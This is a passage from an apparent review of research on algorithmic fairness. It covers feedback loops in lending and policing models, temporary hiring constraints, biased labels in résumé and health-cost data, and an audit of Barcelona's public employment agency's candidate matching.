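| Average change | Rose by 3.2% | Rose from 0.3% to 2.9% | Rose from 0.7% to 21.5% |
| Most influential setting | Lending rule (77% of the variation) | Type of model (97%) | Discovery rate outside hotspots (69%) |

In the policing simulation, officers go where the model predicts crime and find more of it there, and those discoveries become training data for the next prediction. Detecting more of the crime in other areas weakened the loop. The opioid simulation has a similar loop. Patients who are denied adequate medication visit more doctors, and the extra visits can raise their risk scores. Only the lending simulation included a fairness constraint.

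The approval gap grew less when the bank simply maximised profit than when it had to satisfy equal opportunity. But growth was measured as the largest increase over the starting gap, so a bank whose gap stayed at 30 points would do better than one whose gap rose from 5 points to 10. The result therefore shows that equal opportunity was less stable, but not which policy treated the groups more equally.

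Later work has mostly confirmed that meeting a fairness constraint on decisions is a poor predictor of long-run results. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), objectives based on equal opportunity left between a fifth and a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access declined throughout. An objective based on people's outcomes did better.

*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* adds the possibility that applicants stop applying if they feel unfairly treated. This affects measurement as well as the people who leave. If a group's 100 weakest applicants give up after repeated rejections, its approval rate rises even though the lender approves no more of its members than before.

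### Temporary constraints

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) describes how a constraint can make a feedback loop benefit a group. In the model, workers first decide how much to invest in education, then compete for entry-level jobs. Those who get in can move on to a permanent market, where firms hire on past performance. A group's reputation is the share of its members who do well in skilled work, and a better reputation makes education cheaper for the next generation, for example through better access to resources.

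If firms use one standard for everyone, fewer people from the group with the worse reputation have the means to meet it. Few of them enter skilled work, so the group's reputation stays poor and the gap can last indefinitely, even though both groups have the same ability.

The intervention requires firms to fill entry-level jobs in proportion to each group's share of the population, but leaves permanent jobs unregulated. More members of the disadvantaged group then build good records, which improves the group's reputation and lowers the cost of education for those who follow. Hu and Chen proved that the gap between the groups shrinks until it closes. Firms would then hire equally without the rule, so it could end.

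The proof assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups and that a better reputation lowers the cost of education. To show that some people gain and nobody loses, it also assumes that firms want more skilled workers than they can find. Even under these conditions, fairness isn't guaranteed along the way. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), lending policies optimised for long-term equality produced large gaps between groups for the first 20 rounds. Such policies could lose public support before they worked.

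The lending and labour models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the extra people a constraint brings in. In the labour model, these people are as able as everyone else, and their success helps others in their group. In the lending model, many of them may default. An employer or lender considering a temporary constraint therefore needs evidence about how such people fare once accepted, which existing records lack.

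Decisions can also change people's incentives. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports a 2020 study that compared a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance helps people become better qualified, with a "lack of motivation" effect, in which it makes them try less hard. Fairness constraints helped in the long run only if the leg-up effect was stronger.

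Equality also may not last once the rule ends. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that chance alone repeatedly drives them apart temporarily. If one group has even a very small advantage through its social network, the separation can become permanent. On this view, an institution would have to keep monitoring after a temporary constraint had produced equality, and might have to reinstate the constraint.

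### Evidence from systems in use

Almost all of these results are proofs or simulations, some of which start from real data. Missing outcomes do occur in lending, and the stop-and-frisk records came from real police work, but no officer used the corrected model. She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real systems and knew of no data that would let them. Collecting it would mean running a system under many different settings on real people, which they consider ethically questionable.

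Their lending and policing results did agree with earlier theoretical work. For lending, the agreement is weak support because their simulation used the same credit data as Liu and colleagues and took some of its assumptions from that study.

Organisations could test parts of the loop themselves. She and her colleagues suggest comparing new data from a deployed system with the simulation's assumptions, and updating the simulation where they differ. A lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, to learn whether its model underestimates them. This can harm the applicants as well as the lender. Under the one-step model's assumptions, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 credit-score points on average if approved.

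## Wrong labels, missing people and badly chosen targets

When labels are wrong, a model can satisfy a fairness constraint in the records but violate it in reality. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 people, 100 of whom are qualified. The records list all 100 qualified people in B as qualified, but only 60 of those in A. If a model selects 80% of the people listed as qualified in each group and none of A's other 40, it selects 80 of the 100 qualified people in B but only 48 of the 100 in A.

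| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 100 | 100 |
| Listed as qualified | 60 | 100 |
| Qualified people selected | 48 | 80 |
| True positive rate in the records | 80% | 80% |
| Actual true positive rate | 48% | 80% |

Enforcing equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, can make a fair model unfair when labels are wrong. Suppose a better model selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The records list 140 people in A as unqualified, but 40 of them are qualified. The model selects 20 of the 100 unqualified people and 32 of the 40 mislabeled ones, so A's false positive rate appears to be 37%, compared with 20% for B. Enforcing equalized odds on these records would change whom the model selects, so it would no longer treat equally qualified people in A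 and B the same way.

### Fictitious résumés as a test

Researchers rarely know what the correct labels would have been. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, got closer than most by using an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send employers invented applications and vary one characteristic at random. For that study, Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for jobs in retail sales, office administration, security and cleaning in 11 US cities. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old, with comparable skills and experience.

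Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined. The study's design rules out real differences between applicants, so the callback rates should have been equal. In ordinary hiring records, such differences might explain a gap like this.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might do to automate its screening. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, matching the overall callback rate. A false positive is an applicant the model selects but whose label is "no callback". The researchers measured the gap between age groups by subtracting the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones. A positive gap means the model favours younger applicants.

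They tested a common correction, which randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks until both age groups have the same callback rate in the training data. The table shows the results for a random forest.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | +4.2 points |
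| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

Resampling appeared to have overcorrected, leaving a model that favoured older applicants when measured against the original labels, but the same model still favoured younger applicants when measured against the repaired labels. The gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points for a neural network trained on the resampled data.

The repair works as follows:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from age group and the rest of the résumé.
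2. For each résumé, predict the chance of a callback as a younger applicant and as an older one. The difference is the estimated benefit of being younger.
3. Change the callback of the younger applicant with the largest estimated benefit to a rejection, and change one older applicant's rejection to a callback.
4. Repeat step 3 until both age groups have the same callback rate.

Like situation testing, this switches the protected attribute and looks for a change in the prediction, but it corrects labels instead of deleting records.

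An example from the paper shows how repairing labels can widen the measured gap in false positive rates. Among applicants without callbacks, a model selects 30 of 100 younger people and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points. The repair then changes 20 younger applicants' labels from callback to no callback, and 20 older applicants' labels from no callback to callback. The model had selected 15 of the 20 in each group, so the false positive rates become 45 out of 120 (37.5%) for younger applicants and 5 out of 80 (6.25%) for older ones, a gap of about 31 points.

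Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60% compared with resampling, from 4.2 points to 1.7. It also lowered the model's AUC by about one point. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with a callback above a random person without one. The original random forest's AUC was 57.6%, barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about accurate screening models.

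The misleading results became more extreme when the researchers changed the data. After they doubled the difference in callback rates, the resampled random forest had a gap of −3.8 points when measured with the original labels and +13.3 points with the repaired ones. In another test, they removed records until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The resampled neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels, but it favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

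The repair depends on knowing that the callback rates should be equal, which a company cannot establish from its own hiring records. Even in the audit study, nobody knows which individual decisions were discriminatory. The model trained on repaired labels also has an advantage in the comparison, because the same procedure repaired the labels used to test it.

The published algorithm and results also need checking. The algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants who would benefit least from being younger, although its stated aim is to find people for whom age was decisive. According to the published counts, changing about 408 labels in each group would equalise the callback rates. Those changes could move the random forest's gap by at most about 5 points, less than the reported 7.3, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

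### Health spending as a measure of need

Correcting labels does not help if they accurately measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted patients' future healthcare costs, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

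Comparing error rates could easily miss the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case and reports that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and offers extra care to anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. Black patients then need five conditions to qualify, while white patients need four. Perfect cost predictions would still satisfy equalized odds with actual cost as the label.

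Demographic parity would help if both groups were equally sick, but if Black patients were sicker on average, they would still get too little care.

The more direct remedy is to change the prediction target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues made predictions more accurate and more equitable by using a more direct measure of medical need. This may not require new data if the files already include measures of illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Its method, which measures how well a model can learn from each group's data, identified the least biased target using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

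A count of chronic conditions is still imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.

Standard checks may not prompt anyone to reconsider the target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed these checks as a target because it is reliable and easy to measure. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to document who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal.

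### When more data helps

Missing people and missing features need different remedies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's prediction error into three parts.

| Part of the error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model depends too much on which records it happened to get | More records |
| Bias, in the statistical sense | The type of model is too simple for the pattern in that group | A more flexible model |
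| Noise | The available features do not fully determine the outcome | New features |

The gap in expected error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if the groups differ in noise, a model without new information can equalise their expected errors only by making predictions worse than the best possible ones. Hardt and colleagues' randomised thresholds do this when they make decisions about the better-predicted group less accurate.

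To estimate whether more records would help, engineers can train a model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 for both groups, and δ is 10%. A group with 2,500 records has an error of 12%, and one with 100 records has an error of 20%. Collecting 2,400 more records from the smaller group would close the gap. If that group's δ were 15%, however, a gap of 5 points would remain even with equal numbers of records.

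Chen and colleagues fitted such curves to the Adult census data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the random forest missed shrank by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would still be about 4 points, and the gap in false positives about 8 points. The gap in false positives was already 7.8 points with the full training set, so more records of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

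New features might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations the gap was much smaller, at 54% for women and 46% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they were only 3.4% of the sample and white patients were 71%. Group size alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate the predictions are for each group. Adding records narrowed some of the differences between ethnic groups. Error rates among cancer patients still ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, which suggests that hospitals could look for more informative features for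 these patients.

In a third test, which predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, the error was larger for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

This analysis assumes the labels are correct. If a company records only 60% of group A's qualified people as qualified, training on ten times as many records will only make the model reproduce that error more precisely. A lender also cannot collect repayment records from people it never lent to.

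It can also be unclear whether a subgroup's data are skewed at all. *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Lin, Gupta and Jagadish, 2024) looks for combinations of attributes with an unusual ratio of positive to negative records. In the COMPAS data, people aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences included 882 reoffenders and 397 non-reoffenders, a ratio of 2.2, compared with 0.64 in similar subgroups. A decision tree predicted reoffending for 96.5% of the non-reoffenders in this subgroup, compared with 27.6% of all non-reoffenders.

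Lin and colleagues treat such ratios as a sign of biased data collection and adjust the records so that the ratios are closer to those of similar subgroups. But people with many previous offences may reoffend more often, in which case the adjustment would remove a real difference.

### When a constraint can undo the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, training with an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the real population, even if many of one group's favourable records are missing or wrong.

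Suppose again that groups A and B each have 200 people, 100 of them qualified. The best possible rule selects 100 people from each group, 90 of whom are qualified. The records for B are correct, but those for A list a random half of the qualified people as unqualified. Of the 100 people the best rule selects from A, the records now list 45 as qualified and 55 as unqualified. A model that minimises errors as measured against these records will reject all 100.

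| Rule | Errors according to the records | Actual errors | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 80 | 40 | 90%, 90% |
| Best rule in B, reject everyone in A | 70 | 120 | 0%, 90% |
| Reject everyone | 150 | 200 | 0%, 0% |

Without a constraint, training selects the second rule, which makes the fewest errors when measured against the records. The equal opportunity constraint rules it out. Rejecting everyone in B as well would satisfy the constraint but add too many errors, so training selects the best rule instead. The constraint makes the model fairer and reduces its actual errors from 120 to 40.

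The proof relies on four main assumptions:

- The best rule selects the same share of each group.
- The best rule is wrong equally often in both groups, and its errors are random.
- The missing or mislabelled people are a random sample of those in their group with the same true outcome.
- The training data are unlimited.

Group A must also be small enough, and the best rule accurate enough, that rejecting everyone would look worse in the records. Let r be A's share of the population and η the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of A's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the records, and ν the share of those remaining qualified people whom the records list as unqualified. The condition is

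(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.35, so the condition holds. A similar condition ensures that accepting everyone would also look worse. Both conditions hold whenever A is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong for less than a third of people, as long as some correctly labelled favourable records remain.

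Equal opportunity works here because the labelling errors are random. If the mislabelled people are a random sample, a model that selects 80% of the correctly labelled people will select about 80% of the mislabelled ones too. Equal opportunity failed in the example at the start of this section, where the model selected none of A's 40 mislabelled people. Those 40 must have differed from the other 60 in some way that the model could detect.

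Real discrimination is often not random. In an earlier version of their paper, Sariola and colleagues note that in the same résumé experiment, older women faced about twice as much age discrimination as older men in retail sales. A model that uses sex and occupation could learn that pattern, and enforcing equal opportunity between age groups would not necessarily correct it.

Blum and Stangl also compared equal opportunity with two other corrections. The table shows which ones can recover the best classifier under their assumptions.

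| | Favourable records missing | Favourable labels wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because the best rule then appears to have more false positives in the mislabelled group. Reweighting fails when missing people and wrong labels have opposite effects on the base rate and cancel out. Suppose a group has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people, but the records omit 400 of the unqualified and mislabel 100 of the qualified. The recorded base rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%, the same as the true rate. If the other group's rate is also 25%, every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

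Equal base rates are a plausible assumption in some settings. Blum and Stangl cite crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group much more often. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other types of data and model. The extended result still requires the best classifier to be fair, and now also robust in a mathematically defined sense.

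Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the result on a limited number of simulated records. They used equalized odds and deleted varying shares of the minority's favourable records. The minority was 20% of the population, and even the best classifier was wrong for 40% of people. They measured how often a constrained logistic regression with seven parameters agreed with the best classifier.

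The two agreed on an average of 83.7% of decisions with 300 training records, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. At 3,000 records, a model without the constraint did better if no more than 20% of the minority's favourable records were missing. A small organisation with mildly biased records could therefore make its decisions worse by adding the constraint. Less data would probably be needed if the outcome were easier to predict.

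Unequal base rates caused much greater problems. When the best classifier selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42.3% of decisions about the minority, even with 30,000 training records. The best classifier has true positive rates of 86% and 60% in this case, so the constraint excludes it, as equal opportunity would.

The constraint also failed when labels were wrong more often in one group. Blum and Stangl had already proved that equalized odds cannot correct wrong labels, so this failure does not count against their result for equal opportunity. Results were better when one feature was missing for part of the minority. Agreement on decisions about the minority mostly stayed above 95%, but fell to 63.5% when the feature was missing for the whole minority.

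Akpinar and colleagues caution that their simulated biases are much simpler than real ones. Still, the simulations show that engineers need to know roughly how bias entered the records before they can expect a constraint to correct it.

### Gaps across a hiring process

A model may be only one part of a decision. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which suggests candidates to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

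The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these, and the employer makes the final choice.

Small gaps can add up over several stages. If women's chance of passing each of three stages is 90% of men's, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's chance of passing all three is only 73% of men's.

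Across the whole process, the agency appeared to treat women and men equally. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates of women and men were less equal for particular kinds of job and candidate.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
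| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The process also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but there were only 285 records for them.

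The dataset contained no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, employers or analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. Comparing error rates between the age groups in the data would not reveal that one group was missing.

The gap between women's and men's overall shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented effort to reduce it. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so the smaller gap may partly reflect greater competition for jobs.

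The audit could not determine how much TalentClue contributed to any of these gaps. The company did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, and the agency did not record analysts' search terms or the profiles the platform left out. A quarter of the records did not include gender, and none included skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified candidates.

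Correcting TalentClue's ranking would not add older people to the candidate pool, change the terms an analyst searches for or influence whom an employer hires. To find where the gaps arise, the agency would need to start recording searches, excluded profiles and employers' final decisions.
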